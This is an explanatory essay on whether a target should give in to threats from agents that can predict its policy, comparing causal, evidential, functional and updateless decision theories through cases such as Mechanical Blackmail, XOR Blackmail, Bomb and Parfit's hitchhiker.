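# Whether to Give In to Threats from Agents That Predict One's Policy

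## Threats, predictors and the choice of a policy

A threat is a plan to harm someone, the target, unless they comply. The threatener wants to change what the target will do, and would lose something by carrying out the harm. Blackmail, strike threats and nuclear deterrence all roughly fit this definition. It is only a working definition, because people who write about threats disagree about exactly what separates a threat from an offer or a hard bargain.

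Game theorists have studied threats since the 1950s, largely by asking why anybody should believe them. A newer question, from decision theory and artificial intelligence research, concerns threateners that can predict their targets. Such a threatener can work out beforehand whether the target would give in, and make no threat if it wouldn't. Some threats would then be made only because the target would give in. Decision theorists disagree about what a target should do when it receives such a threat, and about whether a threatener with this ability would make threats at all.

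### Credibility and commitment

The older problem is whether the target should believe a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) distinguished threats from what he called warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he is only reporting what he already has an incentive to do. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not do it. Once the trespasser has ignored the threat, it has failed to deter him, and carrying it out would only leave the householder worse off. A trespasser who can follow this reasoning has reason to ignore the threat.

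Schelling's remedy is commitment. The threatener makes sure in advance that he will have to carry out the threat, or will by then prefer to, and lets the target see that he has done so. He may stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the damage. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop commits himself in a similar way, because the other driver then has the last chance to avoid a crash. *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling's later chapter on nuclear deterrence, uses the old image of an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expected the army to run must now work out what the army will do when it cannot. Paradoxically, the threatener gains by giving up options, because a threat works by being believed. Making the punishment more certain also makes it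 less likely that anyone will have to inflict it.

One of Schelling's games shows how a player can gain from commitment. Column moves first and picks I or II. Row sees her choice and replies with i or ii. If Column picks I, the reply i gives Row 1 and Column 2, while ii gives both of them 0. Without a commitment, Row would reply to I with i, so Column picks I and gets 2. But if Row can bind himself before she moves to answer I with ii and II with i, Column gets 0 from I and 1 from II. She therefore picks II, as Row wanted, and he doesn't have to carry out the punishment. Schelling pointed out that this works even if Row has more to lose than Column. The reply ii could hurt Row far more than it hurts her, and she would still pick II, provided she believed that he had bound himself.

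Row has fixed a reaction, a rule of the form "if she does this, I do that". In decision theory, a policy is a rule that settles what an agent does for each thing it might observe, so a committed threat is a policy.

Targets can use commitment too. If a target has visibly bound himself to do what the threatener hopes to prevent, a threat can only harm both. A threat also cannot work against a target who seems too obstinate to heed it or unable to take it in, so the threatener will probably not bother to make it. Schelling's example was Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian leader of the early 1950s, whom British and American diplomats could not seem to get through to. But obstinacy protects the target only if the threatener learns of it before committing himself. Afterwards, Schelling wrote, it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat".

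### What a predictor changes

All of this assumes that a target must show his firmness through an act or a reputation that the threatener can see in time. A predictor, meaning an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast, may not need such evidence. It can simulate the target, or reason about how the target thinks, and so take account of a choice the target has not yet made.

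Newcomb's problem, devised by William Newcomb and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, is the standard example of a choice that someone else has predicted. An agent can take both a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, or she can take only the closed box. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. People who take one box get $990,000 on average (99 percent of a million), and people who take both average $11,000, since they find the million only one time in a hundred. Yet whether or not the million is in the closed box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. The predictor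 has no power over the agent and receives no signal from her choice. The choice and the contents of the box are still correlated, because the predictor acted on a good forecast of that choice, and the theories below differ in how they treat this correlation.

### Four decision theories

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. To compare acts, she imagines changing her act and everything it causes while holding the rest of the world fixed. In Newcomb's problem, her choice does not affect the contents of the closed box, so she holds them fixed and takes both boxes.

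Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. For each act, the agent supposes that she has performed it and asks what she should then expect to be true. Learning that she had left the $1,000 behind would be very good news, because it would make the million 99 percent likely, so she takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because a good forecast of her procedure will match whatever it outputs.

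Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses the policy that looks best before she takes any observation into account, and then follows it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separated two ideas in UDT: comparing policies instead of acts, and imagining a change in the output of the agent's algorithm instead of a change in her physical action. FDT, UDT and related theories are together called logical decision theory (LDT).

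EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box, but they differ in which connections between an agent's act and the world they count. An EDT agent counts any correlation that remains once she has allowed for what she knows. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two events that both depend on the output of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other. An FDT agent treats a competent predictor as a second calculator working on the same sum, and she disregards correlations like the matching colours. FDT requires her to reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output,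 which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory general account of how to do this.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set three of the theories side by side as formulas. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks whatever makes the following quantity largest:

| Theory | Expected utility that the agent maximises |
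|---|---|
| CDT | E[ U given do(act), observations ] |
| EDT | E[ U given act, observations ] |
| FDT | E[ U given do(decision rule) ] |

U stands for utility, E for its expected value, and "do" for an intervention, which sets something from outside, independently of its usual causes. The EDT formula contains no intervention, so the agent's act remains evidence about its causes. In the FDT formula, the intervention sets the rule that produces the act, and so also affects any prediction that depends on the rule. This formula also no longer includes the agent's observations, which may be the more important change for threats.

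### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher shows why. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. If the agent sees the million and then compares her options, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. CDT and EDT both favor taking both boxes, because the agent can already see into the second box and her act gives her no further evidence about what it contains.

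An agent who compares policies evaluates them from her position before she looks in the boxes. Suppose she takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, since she loses nothing by doing so. If her policy on seeing the million is to leave the $1,000, the predictor fills the box 99 percent of the time, and the policy is worth $990,010 on average. If her policy is to take everything, the box is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, and the average falls to $11,000. So she adopts the policy of leaving the $1,000 and follows it even when she can see the million.

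For most purposes the two methods recommend the same behaviour, because responding to what one sees is usually the best policy, as Soares and Fallenstein note. They differ when somebody else has acted on a prediction of the response. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a version of CDT that ignored observations in the same way would also take one box when the boxes are transparent, so the logical notion of dependence is not really what makes the difference there. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present FDT as a choice among acts, though they prefer a formulation in terms of policies. In either form, the agent does not assume that the box she sees is full would still have been full had she chosen differently.

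Choosing a policy is closely related to Schelling's burned bridge. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the transparent boxes in advance and had a way to do it. An agent who chooses policies acts as though she had bound herself, even if she never had the chance. Both sides can accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether an agent who already sees the million has any reason left to care about the average over cases in which she might have seen an empty box.

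### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares combine threats and prediction in a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, sends the target a letter and publishes the information on the internet unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program after starting it. She can predict the target perfectly, and she wants the $1,000 but does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay on receiving the letter.

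Write c for what the target loses by paying and L for what it loses if the threatener carries out the threat. On the threatener's side, let g be the gain from payment, k the loss from carrying out the threat, and f the payoff from making no threat at all. Mechanical Blackmail then has three possible outcomes, with dollars standing for utility:

| Outcome | Target's payoff | Blackmailer's payoff |
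|---|---|---|
| The program never runs | 0 | f = 0 |
| The program runs and the target pays | −c = −$1,000 | g = $1,000 |
| The program runs and the target refuses | −L = −$1,000,000 | −k = −$1,000,000 |

The target would most like to receive no threat, but would rather pay than see the material published. The blackmailer most wants the money, but would rather leave the target alone than start a program that ends in publication. She could lose a thousand times what she could gain, so the quality of her prediction matters a great deal to her.

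The program also solves Schelling's problem. Nobody has to wonder whether the blackmailer would carry out the threat, because by the time the letter arrives she can no longer stop the program, and only the target can still prevent the damage. A blackmailer who cannot make such predictions is still uncertain how the target will respond.

The case descends from one that Soares and Fallenstein called Counterfactual Blackmail. In their version, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code, which suggests how such accurate prediction could be possible. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. Here c and g are $100 million, L and k are at least $150 million, and f is again 0. The demand is up to two-thirds of the threatened loss, compared with a thousandth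 in Mechanical Blackmail, but the payoffs have the same order, and the researcher too acts only when he is quite sure of payment.

Suppose the letter has arrived and the program is running. Should the target wire the $1,000? Would a blackmailer who can predict the target's response have started the program?

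## The case for refusing as a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Carl, who follows CDT, Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Once the letter arrives, Carl and Eve both reason that the program is already running and that they will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so they wire the $1,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. If Carl and Eve had been the sort of people who refuse, she would have left them alone, and either of them would have paid to bind themselves to refusing before she made her prediction.

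Fiona refuses for her own benefit, not out of pride or to protect other people from blackmail. Defenders of FDT and UDT say that refusing leaves her better off even if she never meets another blackmailer, and that Carl and Eve pay because they have misjudged what depends on their decision.

### Fiona's two hypotheticals

In slightly simplified notation, Fiona chooses the act a that makes the following quantity largest:

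E[ U given do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

U is utility and E its expected value, as before. P is her beliefs, expressed as probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world that represents the output of her decision procedure given those beliefs and that observation. To evaluate an act, she sets this variable to that act and follows the graph's arrows to see what else would change, including any forecast of the output. She holds everything else fixed.

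Carl's rule is similar, except that the variable he sets is his physical act and he first updates his beliefs on everything he has seen. Fiona instead uses her observations to determine which variable to set. If she has received the letter, she sets her procedure's output for the input "letter", and if she hasn't, she sets its output for the input "no letter". She doesn't treat the letter's arrival as a fixed fact while she compares her options.

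In Mechanical Blackmail, Fiona compares two hypotheticals. If her procedure's output for the letter is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and almost certainly starts the program, and she pays $1,000 to stop it. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer predicts this and almost certainly doesn't start the program, so she loses nothing, although the program would almost certainly publish the material if it ran. She prefers to lose nothing, so her procedure outputs "refuse".

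| | What they imagine if they pay | What they imagine if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Carl and Eve | The letter has come; they lose $1,000 | The letter has come; they lose $1,000,000 |
| Fiona | The letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter comes; she loses nothing |

Fiona's reasoning is certainly odd, because she imagines a world without a letter while she is holding one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but reply that Carl's hypotheticals are no more realistic. When Carl imagines refusing, he imagines that a perfect predictor expected him to pay and was wrong. If the blackmailer really is a perfect predictor, no target can receive the letter and then refuse. Anyone who compares paying with refusing must therefore imagine away either the blackmailer's accuracy, as Carl does, or the letter, as Fiona does.

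Soares and Fallenstein also give another explanation for the refusal. Before the blackmailer decides whether to make the threat, she has to predict how the target would respond. The target's reasoning about the letter therefore matters both in her forecast and when the actual letter arrives. An agent who follows UDT acts, in a sense, as if it couldn't tell whether it was in the forecast or reading the actual letter. If it is in the forecast, refusing prevents the threat.

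Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Carl and Eve would themselves want to be bound to refuse. If it is rational to bind oneself to refusing, they say, it should also be rational to refuse predictably without being bound, which takes no resources and no advance warning. Even with the letter in her hand, Fiona would not want to become a CDT agent just long enough to pay, because a procedure that made this switch would be a procedure that pays, and the blackmailer would predict that.

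Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately defend FDT by its results. They call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on what the agent does in it, or on forecasts of what she does, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. A blackmailer who targeted Carl for following CDT would be treating him unfairly, but the blackmailer in this case threatens anyone who would pay, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally, so their claim is a generalisation from examples. They also assume that if refusing gives good results across all the situations a target might have faced, she has a reason to refuse in the one she actually faces, but defenders of paying deny this.

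### How rare the threat has to become

A target with a policy of refusing loses nothing to a blackmailer who predicts perfectly, because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never sends the threat. A blackmailer who makes mistakes will sometimes threaten a target who refuses, and that target suffers the full loss. Whether refusing is still the better policy depends on how often this happens.

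Let a_pay be the chance that the threatener makes the threat if the target's policy is to pay, and a_refuse the chance that she makes it if the target's policy is to refuse. A target who pays loses c whenever a threat comes, so the policy of paying costs a_pay × c on average. A target who refuses loses L whenever a threat comes, so the policy of refusing costs a_refuse × L. Refusing is better if

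a_refuse × L < a_pay × c

or, to put it another way, if a_refuse divided by a_pay is less than c divided by L.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the demand is a thousandth of the threatened loss. If the blackmailer threatens every target who would pay (a_pay = 1), refusing is the better policy as long as she mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example just below this break-even error rate of 0.1%. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with a probability of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses.

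Refusing loses less money on average than paying, but the losses fall on a few people. In 10,000 such encounters, targets who pay would lose $1,000 each, or $10 million altogether. If they refused instead, about nine would receive letters and lose $1 million each, or $9 million altogether, and the rest would lose nothing. Fiona refuses even if she is one of the nine, although by then she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

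Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Fiona would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This looks like a mistake, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, giving her more reason to refuse than before. An error rate of 0.11% would support their conclusion, since refusing would cost $1,100 on average and paying would cost $1,000.

With the figure corrected, the example shows that FDT doesn't recommend refusing every threat. If the threatener is equally likely to make the threat whatever the target's policy is, then a_refuse equals a_pay, and refusing is better only if L is smaller than c. But a target who would lose less by refusing than by paying has no reason to pay anyway, so in any serious case Fiona pays, as Carl and Eve do. She would pay a threatener who cannot predict her, or one who threatens everybody regardless of their policies. Carl and Eve take the letter as given,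 so they in effect treat every threatener as one of these.

The size of the demand matters as much as the quality of the prediction. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the case with the virus and the stock-trading agent, the demand is at most two-thirds of the threatened loss. At two-thirds, refusing is the better policy unless the researcher threatens refusers more than two-thirds as often as payers. Even a poor forecaster could probably do better than that. A blackmailer who demands only a thousandth of the loss is much harder to refuse. If she threatens every payer, paying becomes the better policy once she mistakenly threatens more than one refuser in a thousand. If she overlooks half of the payers, a_pay (the rate at which she threatens them) falls to one half, and the break-even error rate drops to 0.05%. The thought experiment doesn't establish whether any real threatener can predict a target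 this well.

### A letter about termites

Carl and Eve behave alike in Mechanical Blackmail. Another case, XOR Blackmail, separates them, and it also helps to show what a policy of refusing can and cannot influence. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical relation that holds when exactly one of two statements is true.)

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts whether the agent would send her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

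- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent receives a letter in which the predictor explains this rule and asks for the money, and the agent has to decide whether to pay. The predictor isn't threatening to do anything to the house, so this is not a threat under the working definition, even though it is called blackmail and has the same aim.

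Eve pays because paying is much better news than refusing. The predictor has told the truth, so she knows that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. Learning that she had paid would mean a loss of $1,000, while learning that she had refused would mean a loss of $1,000,000.

Suppose that termites infest one house in a hundred, and that the predictor makes no mistakes. The two policies then compare as follows:

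| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; lose $1,000 | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; lose nothing | Letter comes; lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The termites cost $10,000 on average under either policy. A policy of paying adds $990, because Eve sends the predictor $1,000 in the 99 cases out of 100 in which her house has no termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2020 paper by Levinstein and Soares, gives the average loss from paying as $11,000 rather than $10,990, because its formula includes the $1,000 payment even when she has termites, although she gets no letter and pays nothing in that case. Refusing is the better policy on either calculation.

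The difference can be far larger. In the version that this case is based on, Soares and Fallenstein imagine a stock-trading agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a company scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends a message under the same kind of rule and asks for $100 million. On average, an agent that refuses loses $600,000, all from the scandal, while one that pays loses $100.2 million.

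The target's policy controls when the letter comes, but it has no influence on the termites. A payer gets the letter when her house is sound, and a refuser gets it when her house is infested. Fiona's graph therefore has an arrow from her procedure's output to the predictor's decision, but none from the output to the infestation. The chance of termites is 1% in both of her hypotheticals, so she has nothing to gain by paying.

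Carl also refuses, because sending somebody $1,000 cannot get rid of termites. But he and Fiona disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Carl thinks he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer, so the predictor would have been wrong. Fiona thinks she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter. This disagreement doesn't affect what they do here, but it does in Mechanical Blackmail, where the harm comes only if the blackmailer starts the program, and whether she starts it depends on her forecast.

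Fiona would pay if the termite case were slightly different. Suppose the predictor released termites into the house of anyone she expected to refuse, and would keep doing so even if nobody ever paid her. The infestation would then depend on Fiona's policy, and $1,000 would be a cheap way to avoid it.

### What an evidential decision theorist can reply

Defenders of EDT have a standard answer, known as the tickle defence, to cases in which it seems to mistake a correlation for an influence. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own motives already has whatever evidence her act could provide. If a hidden condition makes people want to do something, she learns about the condition by noticing the desire, and she learns nothing more by acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, because Eve pays even if she knows herself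 perfectly and knows that she is going to pay. The correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, so Eve cannot remove it by knowing her own motives.

An evidential decision theorist could insist that Eve is right to pay and that everything she believes is true. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have termites, so the payers are $999,000 better off. Paying looks bad only to someone who averages over cases in which no letter came, and Eve knows that she isn't in one of those. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges Eve by the average results of her policy, but it doesn't answer Carl. He objects that her $1,000 buys no protection from termites, and his objection doesn't depend on averages.

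It seems better to concede that Eve is making a mistake and to attribute it to when she decides. Suppose she instead chooses a policy before any letter arrives, still judging each option by what she would expect if she learned she had chosen it. She would expect to lose $10,990 as a payer and $10,000 as a refuser, so she refuses, provided that being a payer is not itself a sign of termites. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless EDT and think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. As far as they can tell, the two theories disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

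This reply keeps the evidential way of comparing options but gives up standard EDT, under which Eve updates on the letter before choosing. In Mechanical Blackmail, learning that she has a policy of refusing would lead Eve to expect no blackmail, so she refuses there too under an updateless version of EDT. The case for refusing therefore requires the target to choose her response without taking the threat as given, and to let her expectations about the threatener vary with that response, but it doesn't require FDT.

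### Choosing a response and choosing a policy

Fiona has chosen her procedure's output for one observation, the letter, while holding separate beliefs about what it would output for others, so strictly speaking she has not yet chosen a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that does choose a policy, but they set it aside because, as far as they can tell, the choice between the two versions matters only in multi-agent problems and doesn't affect any of the problems they discuss.

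Mechanical Blackmail already involves two people, but the blackmailer has little to decide. The story gives her a rule to follow. That rule depends on a single prediction of what the target would do on receiving this particular letter, so nothing else in the target's policy can affect her.

The two versions can differ when the blackmailer has more options. Suppose she has two pieces of damaging information and two programs. She would ask $1,000 to stop the first program and $1,500 to stop the second. The second is riskier for her, so she uses it only if she predicts the target would refuse the first demand and pay the second. If she predicts the target would refuse both, she does nothing.

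Suppose a target expects that she would pay either demand, and she considers one letter at a time. If she refused the first demand, the blackmailer would turn to the second program and she would lose $1,500 instead of $1,000, so she is better off paying. Her answer to the second letter makes no difference, because a target who pays the first demand never receives that letter. She therefore has no reason to change either answer on its own, and she loses $1,000. If she compares whole policies instead, she finds that she would lose nothing by refusing both demands.

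Threateners can often choose whom to threaten, what to threaten them with and how much to demand. A threatener who can predict a target will base these choices on how the target would respond to each possible threat. The target's policy for threats it never receives can therefore affect which threat it does receive. UDT handles this directly because it compares whole policies from the start.

Choosing a whole policy is still not always enough, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case they call Retro Blackmail. The researcher with the virus has obtained the agent's original source code. Afterwards, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The agent would benefit from doing so, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code and would then leave the agent alone.

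A CDT agent doesn't take the chance, because nothing it does now can change the code that the researcher is studying, so it treats his forecast as settled. If he is going to release the virus anyway, the agent would rather be free to pay $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being threatened might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. An updateless version of CDT would refuse in ordinary Counterfactual Blackmail, but it too would pay in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher got the code before the agent made its choice.

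The agent gets the better result only if it treats its own reasoning and the reasoning that the researcher reconstructs from the old code as one computation with one output, as a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) would. If the agent decides to rewrite itself, the researcher finds that it will and never makes the threat.

### What does the forecast depend on?

In these stories, the blackmailer is a good predictor and acts on what she predicts, so her forecast clearly varies with the target's procedure. Outside the stories, the target needs some way to tell whether the forecast varies like this. Fiona's formula doesn't help, because it takes the graph of dependencies as given. Yudkowsky and Soares write that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given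 a detailed account of how to discover what causes what, but nobody has done the same for what depends on the output of a computation.

Part of the trouble is logical, since Fiona has to reason from an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to do this with mathematical proofs. Their algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy would lead to the best one. If it finds none, it tries the next outcome. In Retro Blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. The algorithm cannot prove that paying leads to this outcome, but it can prove that refusing does, since the researcher's reconstruction of the agent would also refuse. It therefore selects refusing.

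This method can go wrong because in ordinary logic a false supposition implies everything. For example, suppose a program always outputs "low", when "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The algorithm can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". It can then prove that if the program did output "medium", the program would earn 3, so the algorithm may recommend "medium". Soares and Fallenstein explain that this cannot happen when the algorithm is evaluating its own choice, but they take the error as a sign that logical implication may be the wrong way to understand "what would happen if". The method also needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, which makes it unsuitable for dealing with a blackmailer who errs at random.

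It is also hard to recognise the same procedure in different places. Two programs can compute the same thing in different languages, or one of them may be disguised. An opponent may match the agent's choice only 80 percent of the time, or work from a rough model of how the agent thinks. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs an account of how similar two procedures must be for a change in one to carry over to the other, and that no full theory of this exists.

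For threats, this gap is practical as well as theoretical, because a human blackmailer isn't running a copy of her target's mind. She may know how the target has behaved before, or only how people in the same position tend to behave. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the agent's eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because her decision has no bearing on the forecast. Similarly, a blackmailer might target people in a certain profession because most of them pay. Refusing would not make the threat any less likely, so a_refuse would equal a_pay, and FDT would recommend paying.

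Most blackmailers presumably fall somewhere between this one and a perfect predictor. Refusing would then change the forecast somewhat, and Fiona needs to know how much. If the demand is a thousandth of the threatened loss, whether she should pay depends on whether the error rate is 0.09% or 0.11%, and FDT offers no method for estimating the rate that precisely.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unproven conjectures, even though each is either necessarily true or necessarily false. People often notice when someone is predicting them, and can think about how a different choice would have affected the prediction. Fiona needs to know only how a particular forecast would have differed if her procedure had produced a different output, which doesn't require a theory of every impossible supposition.

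MacDermott and colleagues are less reassured. They think FDT has "an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could learn what she needs to know, even in principle. The updateless versions of EDT and CDT do better here. An agent who follows updateless EDT could observe how often people who pay and people who refuse receive threats. One who follows updateless CDT would want an experiment that randomly assigned people to the two policies. Either method would produce estimates of a_pay and a_refuse.

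Each estimate could mislead a target, however. Refusers might receive few threats because people with little to hide are more willing to refuse. If so, a target who adopted their policy would not get the same protection. Assigning policies at random would remove that bias, but it would miss any effect a policy has through a forecast made before the assignment, as in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher already has the code.

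## The case for paying once the threat has been made

A target who already has the letter may doubt that these rates matter to her. She has received a threat and the program is running, so she isn't choosing which kinds of people receive threats. Her choice will show whether the blackmailer's forecast was right, but it can't change the forecast. If she pays, she loses $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, which leaves her $999,000 better off.

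This argument needs very few assumptions. A friend who cared only about how the target fares from now on, and who knew everything about the case, including what the blackmailer had predicted and why, would tell her to pay. The program makes one demand and the target expects no others, so she doesn't have the usual reason for refusing real blackmailers, which is that they or others may come back for more.

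### One dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his objections to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In his version of the case, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her target. She predicts her targets extremely well, but not infallibly. The target is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

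Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, the target should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz cannot see how that is relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

A commenter replied that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin would cost the target $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Fiona would pay the dollar if there were even one chance in 100,000 that the blackmailer threatens everyone whose secrets she learns. Schwarz answered that FDT would still recommend refusing some possible blackmailer who is reliable enough. He is right, and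 one such case is enough for his objection in principle. But paying probably seems so obviously right in the example partly because readers picture an ordinary blackmailer, whom Fiona would pay too.

Schwarz also objects to the hypothetical in which Fiona refuses and no letter comes. If no letter comes, she has nothing to refuse, so she cannot be asking what would happen if she refused, at least in the ordinary English sense. Schwarz suggests that defenders should say openly that she is instead supposing that FDT recommends refusing.

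### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each of her options would bring her should take the option that brings her the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he uses a case called Bomb to show that functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't.

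The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of this person to find out which box they would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she expected the person to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She made mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases. She also left a note explaining that she planted the bomb because she expected the person to take the right box.

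CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. Nobody in the story makes a threat, but the structure is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail, because the bomb, like the letter, almost always appears in front of people who would pay to avoid it. A policy of taking the left box saves the person $100 in nearly every case and kills her once in a trillion trillion. It is the better policy unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

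Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replied to MacAskill that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how people come to face it, and should judge a choice across all the ways that process could have gone. Under the probabilities given in the story, people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then says the bet was foolish.

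Unlike the gambler, who cannot withdraw once the dice have fallen, the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box. Another commenter gives an example in which the gambler can also back out. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which a winner receives $200 and a loser owes $100. Nobody can force losers to pay, but the predictor pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid after losing. People who follow Guaranteed Payoffs keep their $100 when they lose, so she never pays them when they win, and the bet is worth nothing to them. People who pay their losses gain $50 on average.

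The thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same difficulty. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He cannot make her pay, but he detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the money. If she knows that she would do this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her to die.

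Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but most also think one should take both boxes when both are transparent and full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent, and conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is described. They also note that a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved her life, which may explain some of the difference.

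A case from the comments on Schwarz's critique removes the gratitude. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and she cannot harm him if he refuses. Before paying him, she had worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday, and she would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. FDT therefore recommends that Fred give her the $9, because people who do so end up with $11 instead of $10. But Fred already has the $20, and it is hard to feel that he owes Alice anything.

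The details of Bomb also matter more than they first seem to. One commenter asked what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, her choice is no evidence of how the real person would respond to a bomb, and UDT also recommends the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box despite the bomb only if the simulated person also saw the bomb and the note. Another commenter thought that a horrible death at a minute probability would confuse anybody's judgement, and suggested replacing it with a $1,000 fine and using a less accurate predictor. Taking the left box is then the better policy if the predictor errs less than one time in ten. Accepting a fine sounds much less mad than burning to death, although a person who can see the fine still loses $900 more by taking the left box than by taking the right.

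### Two calculators with different signs

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether a predictor is running the same algorithm as the agent. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when a familiar one would not. The two machines compute different things if the foreigners use the sign for negative numbers, as we do, but the same thing in different notation if they use it for positive numbers. The physical process is the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that which algorithm it runs depends on our interpretation. One commenter replied that this doesn't matter if the two processes correspond in the respects that the problem depends on, since a simulation that answers in French is still a good guide to what the agent will do.

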